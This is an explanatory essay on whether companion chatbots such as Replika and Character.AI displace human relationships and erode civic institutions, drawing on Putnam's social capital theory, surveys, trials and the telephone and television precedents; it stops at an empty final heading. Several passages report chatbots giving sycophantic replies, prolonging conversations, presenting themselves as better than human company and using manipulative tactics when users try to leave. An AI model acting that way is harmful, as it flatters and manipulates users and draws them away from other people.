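# Could companion chatbots replace human ties and weaken civic institutions?

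## What companion chatbots, social ties and civic institutions are

A companion chatbot is a program designed for friendship, romance or emotional company. Well-known examples are Replika and Character.AI. Many people also talk for company to general assistants such as ChatGPT, which were designed mainly for tasks. Some researchers suspect that using chatbots for company could do harm well beyond the users themselves. They reason that these users would spend less time with other people and come to value them less, and would then join fewer associations and trust strangers less. In time, this would weaken the clubs, congregations, unions and local councils that depend on people turning up.

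Roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have tried an AI companion, and *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (Laine Perfas, 2026) describes social use of chatbots as surging. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of relationships online, in person and with AI. The basic question, posed in Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025), is whether these programs replace human company or supplement it.

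The worry about civic institutions is newer. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart. Under the heading "From bowling alone to chatting alone", they suggested that a wide shift towards AI company could erode the social networks and trust that the political scientist Robert Putnam thought participation sustains. Their data cover wellbeing and time spent with other people, so their suggestion about civic life is an inference.

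### How a chatbot becomes company

A companion chatbot generates its replies with a large language model, software that predicts which words should follow the conversation so far. A persona gives those replies a consistent character. According to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, Replika users choose their character's skin tone, clothes, hobbies and personality traits, and can make it a friend, sibling, mentor or romantic partner. Character.AI has many personas, from fictional characters to therapists, and users can write their own.

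Companion chatbots can continue earlier conversations because the company's software stores facts about the user and supplies them to the model later. According to Replika's help page *Profile Information*, the app usually retains details such as favourite books, hobbies, and the friends and family a user mentions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, treats this continuity as one source of attachment, along with closely tailored replies and a stable personality.

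A companion chatbot also answers immediately at any hour. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, point out that people often want support late at night or right after a quarrel, when friends are asleep, busy or in no mood to help. Confiding in a chatbot also carries little risk of embarrassment or of burdening a friend.

Companion chatbots also differ in tone. Replika's marketing promises a companion "Always on your side", and researchers call replies that flatter or agree too readily sycophantic. *INTIMA* (2025), a standard test of how chatbots behave as companions, separates replies that reinforce companionship from replies that maintain boundaries. Replies that reinforce companionship may take the user's side against common norms, prolong the conversation beyond what the user asked for, or present the chatbot as better than human company. A reply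 that maintains boundaries might suggest talking to a person instead. Because makers can tune a chatbot to pull users away from other people or nudge them back, "a chatbot" can't be treated as a single intervention.

All of this can happen even when users know they are talking to a machine. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) notes that people readily apply social norms to interactive systems they know are artificial, a finding supported by decades of research.

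General assistants have most of the same features. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says the assistant can draw on past chats, and sycophancy is a known problem in chatbots of every kind. Shi and colleagues argue that people often begin using general assistants for emotional support by accident. For example, a worker who asks for help with a tense email might end up venting about a colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor might reveal how frightened they are. Some people also see companion chatbots as tools. When Zhang and colleagues asked continuing Character.AI users to describe their relationship with its chatbots, 40.5% of the descriptions at follow-up fell under "tool, assistant and system", almost as many as fell under "supportive companion".

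How people use a chatbot therefore matters more than how the product is labelled. *Companionship use* means talking to any chatbot for company or emotional support, and *instrumental use* means using one for tasks such as writing, work or finding information. A *heavy user* is someone near the top of the range for time spent or messages sent, though each study sets its own cutoff. Lawmakers also find it difficult to decide which products count as companion chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, defines a companion chatbot partly by its capacity to meet "a user's social needs" and to sustain a relationship over many interactions. Shi and colleagues want such rules to cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini unambiguously.

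### Social ties and civic life, and how surveys measure them

*Social capital* means the networks, habits of reciprocity and trust that let people act together. In *Trust and social capital*, Algan says that scholars agree little on how to define or measure it, and sets out four aspects: personal relationships; the support people can draw from them; civic engagement; and trust and co-operation. No single question captures all four, so surveys measure them separately. To measure support, Zhang and colleagues asked how far people agreed with the statement "There are people who give me support and encouragement."

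If social capital includes friendships, then a study that finds chatbot users see fewer friends has by definition found a loss of social capital, even if it has no evidence about clubs or councils. Testing whether chatbots weaken civic institutions therefore requires a separate measure of civic life.

*Civic institutions* are the bodies through which people run common affairs, such as clubs, unions, congregations, parties, school committees and local councils. Participation in them is usually measured by *association membership*, which means belonging to voluntary groups and taking part in them. Interviewers commonly read out a list of types of organisation and ask whether the respondent is an active member, an inactive member or not a member of each. The distinction between active and inactive members matters because some people only pay an annual subscription, while others chair meetings.

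*Social trust* is the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends measuring it by asking "in general how much do you trust most people?" on a scale from zero to ten. An older question asks people to choose between saying that "most people can be trusted" and that one must be very careful. A person may trust their neighbours but not most people, and the OECD has a separate question about trust in people one knows personally. It also asks separately about trust in parliament, the police and the civil service.

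*Loneliness* is the felt lack of wanted company. *Social isolation* is having few contacts, whether or not one minds. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) makes the same distinction between a painful feeling and an objective lack. *Measuring loneliness*, from Britain's Office for National Statistics, recommends the Three-Item Loneliness Scale, which begins with "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Respondents choose between "hardly ever or never", "some of the time" and "often". Researchers measure isolation by asking how many people someone interacted with that day, and for how long.

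Chatbots could reduce loneliness without increasing social contact. Someone who chats with one every evening may feel less lonely while seeing nobody. The feeling may matter most for that person's peace of mind, but a parish council or a football club needs people to attend in person.

### One correlation, three explanations

Three ideas recur in the debate. *Displacement* is the hypothesis that a technology takes time and attention away from human contact or reduces people's need for it. *Complementarity* is the hypothesis that the technology adds to human contact, supports it, or fills a gap where it is missing. *Selection* is the possibility that people who are already lonely may choose the technology. This makes simple comparisons unreliable, because loneliness and use can be correlated even if the technology neither displaces nor complements human contact.

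Nora, an invented user, spends an hour every evening with a chatbot. She scores 7 on the three-item loneliness scale, which runs from 3 (least lonely) to 9. Her neighbour, who uses no chatbot, scores 4. A survey of a thousand people like Nora and a thousand like her neighbour would show that chatbot users are lonelier, but at least three different histories could have produced that result.

Three different histories could explain Nora's loneliness score of 7. In the first, an example of displacement, she once scored 4, but she began spending her evenings with the chatbot instead of ringing her sister, the calls stopped and she became lonelier. In the second, an example of selection, she moved to a city where she knew nobody, reached 7 and only then downloaded the app, which changed nothing. In the third, the move left her at 9, and the chatbot brought her down to 7 by helping her through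 the evenings and giving her the courage to accept an invitation. This last case combines selection with complementarity, and although the chatbot helped her, the survey would still record her as a lonely person who uses one regularly.

Real populations probably include people like each of these Noras. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) provides some direct evidence of selection. It found that people with smaller social networks were more likely to give companionship as their reason for using chatbots. However, the association was weak, and network size had no detectable link with how intensively people used them. These results don't rule out substantial displacement.

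Chatbots can displace human contact without any emotional involvement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, observe that an assistant may replace the colleague or relative whom the user would otherwise have asked for help. They also acknowledge that it may instead free time for friends by speeding up work.

### Four links in the claim

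The route from a chatbot to a weaker town council has four links:

1. Using chatbots reduces people's contact with one another, or their wish for it.
2. The loss lasts, and people do not make it up elsewhere.
3. Fewer personal ties lead to less civic participation and less social trust.
4. The change reaches enough people for civic institutions to lose members, volunteers or goodwill on a scale that matters.

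All four links have to hold. The second breaks if Nora stops calling her sister for a month but resumes once the novelty fades, or if she loses the calls but joins a running club. The third is not obvious, because plenty of people with many friends never attend a meeting, and some devoted committee members have few friends outside the committee. Scale matters too, because institutions lose little if heavy users are few or are mostly people who would not have joined anything anyway. A slight drop in willingness to take part across a whole population could do more damage than a severe one among a few thousand enthusiasts.

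### Reading the evidence

Loneliness has no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants lowered loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to a comparison group. If a hundred people were ranked by loneliness, an effect of that size would move the person in the middle about four places. On the "I feel lonely" item in the first survey by Zhang and colleagues, one standard deviation was 1.87 points, so 0.10 would be about a fifth of a point. The two teams used different loneliness measures, so this conversion is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, which is small. A small average effect can also hide large changes in a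 few people.

In surveys, by contrast, the same kind of number describes a difference between people. Zhang and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.17 between intensity of chatbot use and time with people in person, meaning that users one standard deviation higher on intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time in company. Nobody has shown that changing one person's chatbot use would produce this difference.

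Associations also get weaker over a chain of steps. More time in company was associated with higher wellbeing, with a coefficient of about 0.14, and multiplying this by the earlier coefficient gives an indirect association of roughly −0.02. Any effect of chatbots on councils would pass through several steps, so each link would need to be strong for the overall effect to be detectable.

How strongly a result supports a causal claim depends on the study's design. In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the treatment, so both groups should have similar proportions of lonely and sociable people, and the results don't depend on who chooses to use a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues ran a *deactivation experiment*, a trial that pays randomly chosen users to stop. They assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. This design tests the effect on established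 users, while a trial that introduces people to chatbots can test only the effect on new users.

Trials also have weaknesses. Participants know which group they are in, and more may drop out of one group than another. In the fourteen-day group, 85.9% completed the final survey of the trial period, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Most of these participants were also instrumental users, so the result is only indirect evidence about companionship use. And a trial that removes AI from a few hundred scattered people for two weeks cannot show how a town changes when everyone has access to it for ten years.

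A *long-run survey* follows the same people over time. It can cover years of ordinary life and show which change came first, if the researchers measure everything from the start. Zhang and colleagues asked about time spent with other people only in their second wave, so their data cannot show whether chatbot use rose before or after that time fell. Only 439 of their original 1,182 participants came back. Even with full data, an unmeasured event such as a divorce or an illness might cause both changes.

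A *natural experiment* uses an accident in place of random assignment. For instance, hills might block a television signal in one valley but not in the next. If the valleys were otherwise alike, later differences in club membership can be attributed to television. Of these designs, this one is best suited to questions about institutions because it can cover whole communities over many years. Its weakness is that the valleys may differ in other ways, since hills affect more than reception. Chatbots are also harder to study this way because they reach almost anyone with a phone at much the same time, which leaves researchers few communities without them for comparison.

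## The case that chatbots will replace human ties and weaken civic life

### Putnam on clubs, trust and evenings at home

The theory behind the worry about civic institutions comes from Putnam. He spent twenty years comparing Italy's regional governments, which looked identical on paper but differed greatly in how well they worked. The successful regions had high voter turnout, many newspaper readers, and many members of choral societies and football clubs. In *Bowling Alone*, Putnam (1995) argued that these networks were a precondition for economic modernisation, not just a by-product of it.

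On this account, a choir can improve a council because of what people learn by meeting regularly. Members do each other favours without keeping a strict tally, expecting that somebody will help them in turn. Putnam calls this generalised reciprocity. They also hear who keeps promises and who doesn't, so members have more to lose by cheating. A group that has raised money for a new roof, for example, knows how to go about the next job. Members also come to think less in terms of "I" and more in terms of "we". All of this encourages social trust.

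Putnam's theory depends on members meeting each other. The American Association of Retired Persons grew from 400,000 members in 1960 to 33 million in 1993, but Putnam gave this little weight because most of them only paid dues and perhaps glanced at a newsletter. He took support groups more seriously, but he quoted the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's view that they impose only "the weakest of obligations," with people coming if they have time and leaving quietly if they are dissatisfied. By that standard, undemanding company builds little social capital even among people, and a chatbot demands less of its user than any support group does of its members.

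Putnam's evidence of decline came from membership rolls and surveys. Between 1967 and 1993, the average number of groups Americans belonged to fell by about a quarter or more at every level of education. Between 1980 and 1993, the number of bowlers rose by 10% while bowling in leagues fell by 40%. Putnam thought the real loss was the conversation over beer and pizza. A reply to Putnam in The American Prospect (2001) argued that better measures of participation would make the decline less striking.

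In a follow-up essay, Putnam looked for a cause. There was some evidence against an obvious candidate, lack of time. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey had estimated that Americans gained five hours of free time a week between 1965 and 1985, though other researchers disputed this. Over roughly the same period, time diaries showed that visiting and informal socialising fell by perhaps a quarter and time in clubs by about half. If the estimate is right, people spent less of their leisure together even though they had more of it.

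Putnam mainly blamed television. In his 2000 book, *Bowling Alone*, he also blamed two-career families, suburban sprawl and changing values between generations. The book describes leisure that had become "more homebound and more solitary", as the Los Angeles Times review *Strike, Spare and Scratch* put it, with fewer dinner parties, card games and visits to neighbours.

Another review, *The Public Vanishes*, points out that Putnam's book attributes the fall in civic activity largely to older, more engaged generations dying off, whereas people of all ages cut back on card games and entertaining at home. If dinner parties and public meetings declined for different reasons, evidence that a technology such as chatbots reduces one is weak evidence that it reduces the other.

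### From bowling alone to chatting alone

Putnam does not seem to have made the argument about chatbots himself. In an interview for CNN's *Disconnected* (2025), he repeated that people who were more exposed to television were more isolated and less involved in their communities. He added that young people's isolation had begun to rise before the big social media companies existed. He did not mention AI, but the presenter, Fareed Zakaria, predicted at the end of the programme that it would greatly strengthen all the forces his guests had described. A few months later, Putnam told a symposium at Dartmouth that prolonged isolation could threaten the stability of democracy, and linked such isolation to support for Donald Trump. Lichtenberg (2025), in *An apology to Gen Z, from the Harvard scholar behind ‘Bowling Alone’*, reports the speech at length and records no remark about AI.

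Others have extended Putnam's theory. An essay in UnHerd proposes a darker 2026 sequel to his book, called "Talking Alone", arguing that people have now withdrawn from private social rituals as well as public ones. Zhang and colleagues make the case more carefully.

They argue that a chatbot can take up someone's social attention without involving another person. A phone call or a group chat may replace a meeting in person, but it still connects people. If Nora confides in a chatbot instead of ringing her sister, her sister also misses the call and any comfort or news she would have got from it. Zhang and colleagues call such losses second-order effects.

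Chatbots may pose a greater risk to human ties than television does, because they can replace conversations as well as take up time. An evening spent with either leaves a friend without company. But someone who watched television for three hours still had to find a person to talk to about a horrible day at work, while a chatbot user can have that conversation with the chatbot.

Comparing chatbot users with non-users would also understate the loss of human contact, because the users' friends lose conversation too. Suppose that ten people in a group of a hundred take up chatbots, and each gives up three hours a week of one-to-one conversation with friends who don't use them. The users lose thirty hours between them, and their friends lose another thirty, which averages twenty minutes for each of the ninety non-users. Researchers who compared the two groups would find a gap of two hours and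 forty minutes per user, which adds up to less than twenty-seven of the sixty hours lost. This assumes that the friends don't call somebody else instead, and some of them surely would.

When one member of a club stays away, the others can each lose more than an hour. If one of four bridge players stays at home, for example, the other three cannot play. To detect this kind of damage, researchers would have to survey whole clubs or circles of friends. They should find that people who never use chatbots receive fewer calls and invitations once those around them start.

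Zhang and colleagues argue that if contact declines in many relationships in this way, people may take less part in social life generally, and so stop renewing the social capital that depends on it. The link between participation and social capital rests on Putnam's theory.

### How chatbots could displace people

Putnam set four tests for any suspected cause of civic decline, and they also work well for chatbots. The proposed cause must be correlated with disengagement, and the correlation must hold after researchers account for factors such as age. The proposed cause must also have changed at the right time. Finally, it must not be a result of disengagement, which for chatbots is the problem of selection, since people who are already disengaged may be more likely to use them. The timing test rules out chatbots as the cause of a decline that began in the 1960s, so the claim has to be that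 they will make it worse.

People who make this claim have several mechanisms in mind and often run them together. They are worth separating, because they predict different things.

The simplest argument is that chatbots take time away from other people. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, told CNN that if children spend eight hours a day on touchscreens, they have less time for other things, including friends and sleep. In *AI Companions*, Baggot warns that dependence on chatbots can reduce both the time and the quality of care people give to others. If time were all that mattered, an hour of spreadsheet help from a chatbot would displace as much human contact as an hour of romance with one. Time-use diaries would show people seeing less of each other as their chatbot hours rose, and contact would recover soon after they stopped.

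But people may be making time for chatbots by watching less television. Putnam reported that people who worked long hours watched almost 30% less television but spent no less time on organisations.

A chatbot might also satisfy the need for company that would otherwise send someone out of the house. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, lead author of the Character.AI surveys, called AI companionship a "social snack", and the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* makes a similar comparison. Baggot likens loneliness to hunger, a sign of a deeper need. Someone who eases that loneliness at home has less reason to accept an awkward invitation. The Survey Center on American Life's *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Us Lonelier?* (2023) predicted that AI would reduce people's desire to be around one another.

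On this view, a ten-minute chat could keep someone at home as effectively as a two-hour one. The most comforting chatbots would do the most damage, because users who felt less lonely would make fewer plans with other people. In *To Bot or Not to Bot?*, Fisher asks whether curing loneliness would justify more isolation. A study that finds chatbots relieve loneliness therefore doesn't refute the civic argument, and might support it. Chatbots could also reduce human contact by meeting practical needs, since participants whom Zhao and colleagues paid to give up AI said they had asked other people for help instead.

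Shi and colleagues are more concerned with habit. They describe emotional support from AI as path-dependent, meaning that each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. Someone who confides in a chatbot and finds it better than expected revises their opinion of what it can do, and is more inclined to go back the next time they are upset. Much the same happens when a coworker responds warmly and gradually crowds out other confidants. But Shi and colleagues argue that a chatbot, unlike a coworker, has no bad days. It is always available and rarely seems distracted, so going back to friends, with their moods and prior engagements, starts to seem harder.

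If this argument is right, people randomly assigned to have personal conversations with a chatbot should later turn to people less often, even when friends are free to talk. The shift should grow with repetition and persist for some time after the chatbot is gone. If chatbots only took up people's time, the effect would end as soon as people stopped using them. Shi and colleagues cite a month-long trial in which participants' stated preferences moved from humans towards AI, though they acknowledge that stated preferences may not match what people do.

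These mechanisms explain why someone might see less of a sister or a friend, but none is specifically civic. Much of the published alarm is also limited to personal losses. Routledge (2026), for instance, warns in *I've spent 25 years studying loneliness* that AI is about to make loneliness much worse. Those who make the civic argument most forcefully tend to talk about friction, the effort of dealing with someone who disagrees, misunderstands or wants something else.

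The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle, the best-known proponent of this view, argues in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI* that people understand others better when they make common cause with someone different from themselves. When they retreat to screens, they lose practice at negotiating differences, "and civil society suffers as well". She told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that chatbot users praise the absence of friction and second-guessing, and that democracy depends on embracing friction. She added in a podcast interview (Hayes, 2026, *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*) that people begin to judge their human interactions by what a chatbot can deliver. According to a New York Times review quoted on her website, her 2026 book ends with a warning that chatbots have been pacifying people who ought to be more engaged in civic life.

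Pope Leo XIV (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Catholic teaching about the person. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, he warns that technology that exploits the need for relationships can damage "the social, cultural and political fabric of society". He thinks this happens when people substitute AI systems for human relationships and surround themselves with "a world of mirrors". In his view, they then lose the chance to meet others, who are always different from them and with whom they must learn to live.

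Alice Evans, a social scientist at King's College London, made a related point on CNN about entertainment technology in general. She said that when she was young, her friends hung out in her garage because they had nothing better to do, and the boys and girls there heard each other's side of things.

This mechanism bears most directly on bodies like school committees and parish councils, where much of the work is listening to and compromising with people one didn't choose. It also leads to the most distinctive predictions. Heavy users would become less willing to compromise, or would quit groups sooner after a quarrel, even if they saw as many people as before. Chatbots that flatter their users would do more harm than ones that disagree with them. Social trust should also fall, since people would have fewer experiences of strangers being reasonable. Turkle's evidence comes mainly from interviews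 and fieldwork, which are good for learning why people like chatbots but can't establish whether users become worse committee members.

Commercial incentives could strengthen all of these effects. Shi and colleagues point out that companies have reason to maximise time spent, messages sent and return visits, which encourages them to build flattering chatbots. Some companion apps also use manipulative tactics when users try to leave. Company leaders don't necessarily describe replacement as the goal. AEI quotes Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, predicting that people would talk to AI every day "in addition to" friends and family. An experiment could test the effect of these incentives by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of the same chatbot, one tuned for engagement and the other tuned to send them back to people. If the incentives matter, the engagement group should see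 less of their friends than the other group.

Turkle also describes how chatbots could weaken institutions without replacing anyone's friends. Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, quotes her complaint that governments cut funding for therapy and social work while technology companies offer chatbots to fill the gap. Turkle asks what happens when no community resources remain and people can only sit alone talking to a machine. Evidence for this would appear in public budgets if officials closed a youth club or a drop-in centre and cited a chatbot as the substitute. Even people who had never used a chatbot would then have fewer places to meet.

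## The case that chatbots add to human ties or fill gaps

What a chatbot displaces depends on what its user would otherwise be doing. A patient awake in hospital at three in the morning probably isn't choosing between a chatbot and a friend. Defenders of companionship use start from cases like this, where there was no human company to lose. They also argue that chatbots let shy people practise for human contact, that lonely people choose chatbots more often than chatbots make people lonely, and that chatbots save time that people can then spend with one another. These four arguments don't depend on one another.

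### Company when nobody else is there

*Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, an early study of 59 Replika users, found that 14 had started using it because they were lonely. They often had few chances to meet people or were very anxious around them. One man had been alone in a hospital. Four users had health problems that kept them from getting around.

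Accounts from 2026 are similar. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), many users said they turned to AI because they had little company in their daily lives, though some still wanted more human relationships. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* quotes Sara Megan Kay, who has an AI husband and spent years trying to get what she needed from people: "We're lonely, not stupid." Fair Observer's *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Amie, But Loneliness Is Real* (2026) argues that for many lonely people the alternative to a chatbot may be no connection at all.

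If companion chatbots usually fill gaps rather than replace human ties, the argument that they weaken civic institutions fails at its first step. A housebound woman who would never have attended the parish council takes nothing from it when she downloads Replika. Time diaries would show her chatbot use replacing television, scrolling or lying awake, while her calls and visits held steady. If the app went down for a week, she would go back to the television, not to her friends. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes trials in which chatbots briefly relieved loneliness. These results are consistent with gap-filling but can't establish it, because the trials don't show what participants would have done instead.

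The best reply from the displacement side is that people who adopt a chatbot for empty evenings can also use it when a friend is free. One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, said that talking to her AI companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Others spent increasing amounts of time with their companions at the expense of friends. Companionship use can also grow over time. Among the 331 people still using chatbots at the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, the number who described their use in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217.

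*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey, found that students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second wave tended to be less lonely at the third. But this association was stronger among students who began with more support from people. This is a problem for the view that chatbots mainly fill gaps, because we would then expect students with the least human support to benefit most.

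### Practising for people

An anxious person who avoids conversation gets no practice at it and may come to dread it more. With a chatbot, they can practise admitting to a worry or asking for a favour, and try again if they get it wrong, without embarrassing anybody. If it goes well, they may then try it with a person.

The clearest example is Noora, a chatbot for practising conversation. Axios reports that in a Stanford study, autistic adults who practised with Noora developed empathy skills that carried over to real conversations. This shows that practising with a chatbot can work when it is designed for that. Replika and Character.AI have a different purpose, and only four of the 59 early Replika users said they had come to improve social skills or learn about themselves.

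If ordinary chatbots work this way too, anxious users should become less anxious, see more of other people, and use the chatbot less as they need it less. *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of people who use AI to help with their personal communication, found something like this in about half of its participants. They said AI had helped their relationships, and they tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned to communicate well on their own. The other half noticed little or no effect, but most of them wanted to keep using it.

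That pattern would make the benefits of rehearsal hard to detect in surveys. If people who benefit stop using chatbots and people who don't benefit continue, a survey of current users will mostly reach the second group. Researchers would have to find former users to count the people who benefited.

The objection is that talking to a partner who never takes offence is poor preparation for talking to people who do. The findings on vocational students give this some support. Students who felt more supported by chatbots later reported more anxiety about social interaction, and the more anxious students were later lonelier. This is the opposite of what we would expect if chatbots were good practice, but it doesn't prove that they caused the anxiety, since students who were already becoming more anxious may have relied on them more.

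### What users report

The most cited evidence of benefit comes from users' self-reports. In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika. They collected the data in late 2021, before ChatGPT, when Replika mixed generated replies with scripted ones.

About 63% of the students described at least one benefit. Half valued Replika as a friend or companion, and nearly a quarter described changes in how they thought or behaved. One said Replika's advice had made it easier to handle stress in a current relationship. Thirty students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide.

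Maples and colleagues also asked how Replika had affected the students' relationships with people. Among the thirty students, 37% reported that Replika had stimulated their human interactions, 13% that it had displaced them, and 50% reported neither. Among the other 976, the figures were 23%, 8% and 69%.

Roughly three students reported a gain for every one who reported a loss, but the sample favours that result. Only students who had used Replika for more than a month could take part, which left out anyone who tried it and soon gave up. The researchers recruited by email from a list of the app's users and offered a $20 gift card for a survey that took 40 to 60 minutes. People who liked Replika were probably more willing to spend up to an hour writing about it. Maples and colleagues warn of this selection bias. The study also had no comparison group of students without the app.

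Another problem with the survey is that people notice some effects more easily than others. A student will remember an argument that Replika helped settle but may never notice that they call friends less often, and the survey didn't include those friends.

*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited users from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship. It interprets such users' accounts as showing how people understand their own use, but says they can't establish whether chatbots improve wellbeing or displace human relationships. Similarly, the account of the woman who lost interest in talking to her boyfriend is evidence that some users experience displacement, but weak evidence of how many do.

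### Who chooses chatbots

Ninety per cent of the students in the Replika survey counted as lonely, compared with 53% in earlier research on American students. Lonely students may have been more likely to download Replika, or using it may have made students lonelier. Maples and colleagues say they can't tell whether loneliness drew the students to the app.

Several studies from 2026 sort users into types instead of averaging across all users. In *Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use*, Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the kinds of support they got from AI and found five groups. The largest group (378 people) relied on AI most for emotional support and company. It also reported the least support from people in real life, averaging 1.76, and the lowest wellbeing. The 154 people who got the least support of any kind from AI averaged 3.58 on real-life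 support and had the highest wellbeing.

Either selection or displacement could produce this pattern. Selection does not easily explain why the group that relied on AI for company reported the lowest need for support from others, since people who turned to AI because they badly wanted company would presumably report a high need. Perhaps they were solitary by temperament, or perhaps the chatbot had already reduced their need. The gap in wellbeing between the two groups is also about three standard deviations, so large that it might partly reflect how people answered the questionnaire. Wang-Sun and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory.

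Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, identified five groups among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. The most attached group, about thirty people, was the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a seven-point loneliness scale. The most detached group, who saw AI mainly as a tool, averaged 4.05.

| Study | Group most attached to AI, or most reliant on it for company | Group least attached or reliant |
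|---|---|---|
| Wang-Sun and colleagues (China) | Lowest wellbeing: 1.73 | Highest wellbeing: 3.60 |
| Sahandi and Banks (US and UK) | Least lonely: 2.63 | Most lonely: 4.05 |

The two studies measured different things, so scores cannot be compared across rows. Still, together they make it hard to portray chatbot users simply as lonely people. In the study by Sahandi and Banks, group membership explained only 4% of the variation in loneliness, but 34% of the variation in how far people felt that AI met their need for closeness and care. People were asked, among other things, how close and connected interacting with the AI made them feel "with others", which could mean a gain in human relationships, but Sahandi and Banks interpret it as a benefit confined to the relationship with the AI.

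*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for such mixed results. The researchers interviewed thirty members of a Chinese-language community who were in intimate relationships with AI. They concluded that the AI intensified users' existing emotional states, improving some people's lives, worsening others' and having little effect on the rest. If so, an average effect near zero could include some users who recovered and others who withdrew.

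If the selection argument is right, surveys that follow people over time should show that loneliness comes before chatbot use, and that a change in someone's use is not followed by a change in their loneliness. In experiments, people randomly assigned to use a chatbot should end up no lonelier than people who were not.

Advocates of displacement can cite a 2026 study by Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn that surveyed the same 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. According to the Association for Psychological Science, it linked even small increases in chatbot use to greater loneliness. A stable difference between lonely and sociable people can't easily explain a change within one person, though an event such as a break-up still could. Even if selection explained the whole link, it would show only that chatbots don't cause loneliness, and showing that they help would take separate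 evidence.

### Saved time, and the home telephone

The time-saving argument applies mostly to chatbots used for practical tasks. Suppose the secretary of an allotment association spends two hours writing up the minutes of each meeting, and a chatbot cuts this to twenty minutes. She might use the saved time to visit a friend. She might also be more willing to stay on as secretary, which would help the association directly. The second possibility is conjecture, but it illustrates how chatbots could affect civic institutions without first changing anyone's friendships.

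In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks socialised more. If they had been spending the time AI saved them with other people, giving it up should have left them with less time for company. People also don't automatically spend spare time on clubs, if the estimates of American leisure that Putnam cited are right.

The best precedent for the optimists is the home telephone, which made it much easier for people to reach each other. Fischer (2021), in *Close and Far*, recalls early predictions that it would "abolish loneliness". Others feared the reverse. In 1926 the Knights of Columbus, a Catholic fraternal society, wondered whether the telephone was breaking up "the old practice of visiting friends", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn't the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016). Telephone companies had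 first sold it as a business tool, and in 1909 one manager was annoyed to find that 30% of calls were "idle gossip", averaging seven and a half minutes.

Claude Fischer, a sociologist at Berkeley, studied the telephone's social effects in his book *America Calling* (1992). He examined the industry's marketing and the spread of telephones across the country. He also compared households and wrote social histories in three Californian towns, Antioch, Palo Alto and San Rafael, where he and his assistants interviewed 35 elderly residents. *Claude Fischer's America Calling* (2013), a reader's summary of the book, lists two main findings. Telephones made it easier to organise events, so people organised more of them and saw more of each other in person. People also used the telephone mainly to get closer to those they already knew, often nearby, although its promoters had expected it to connect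 them with distant strangers.

The historian Daniel Boorstin thought much the same, and Vanderbilt quotes him in *The Call of the Future* as saying that the telephone "was only a convenience" for doing what Americans already did. Fischer has since applied similar reasoning to smartphones in *The Myth of the Loneliness Epidemic*, where he says that people mainly use them to talk to or text people they know in person. He does see signs that friendship activity fell in the 2010s, especially among unmarried young adults, but doubts that phones were responsible.

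The evidence for the telephone precedent has gaps. Reed (2000), in *Book Review*, praised Fischer's mix of statistics and case studies but questioned how he had sampled some of his documents. The elderly residents were recalling events from decades earlier. Selection can also make a technology look better or worse than it is. Smithsonian magazine cites research in which people with telephones wrote more letters than people without them, but sociable people may simply have been more likely to have a telephone and to write letters.

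Even if Fischer was right about the telephone, a chat with a machine differs from a call because there is no person at the other end. A chatbot could still offer similar benefits by helping Nora plan a party or reminding her to ring her sister. ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults, does remind its users to contact other people. But the early telephone service most like a companion chatbot was probably the Telephone Herald, which began in Budapest. Vanderbilt calls it a kind of "protoradio". Subscribers lay down, put a receiver to their ear and listened to an editor reading the news. Television is a closer precedent than the telephone for a device that fills the home with voices but doesn't connect its owner to anyone.

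## What television did to association membership and trust

In 1950, barely 10% of American homes had a television set, and by 1959, 90% had one. Americans who grew up after that joined fewer groups than their parents had, voted less and were less likely to say that most people can be trusted. In *Tuning In, Tuning Out*, Putnam (1995) estimated that the growth in viewing might directly account for a quarter to a half of the fall in social capital.

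### How Putnam reached his estimate

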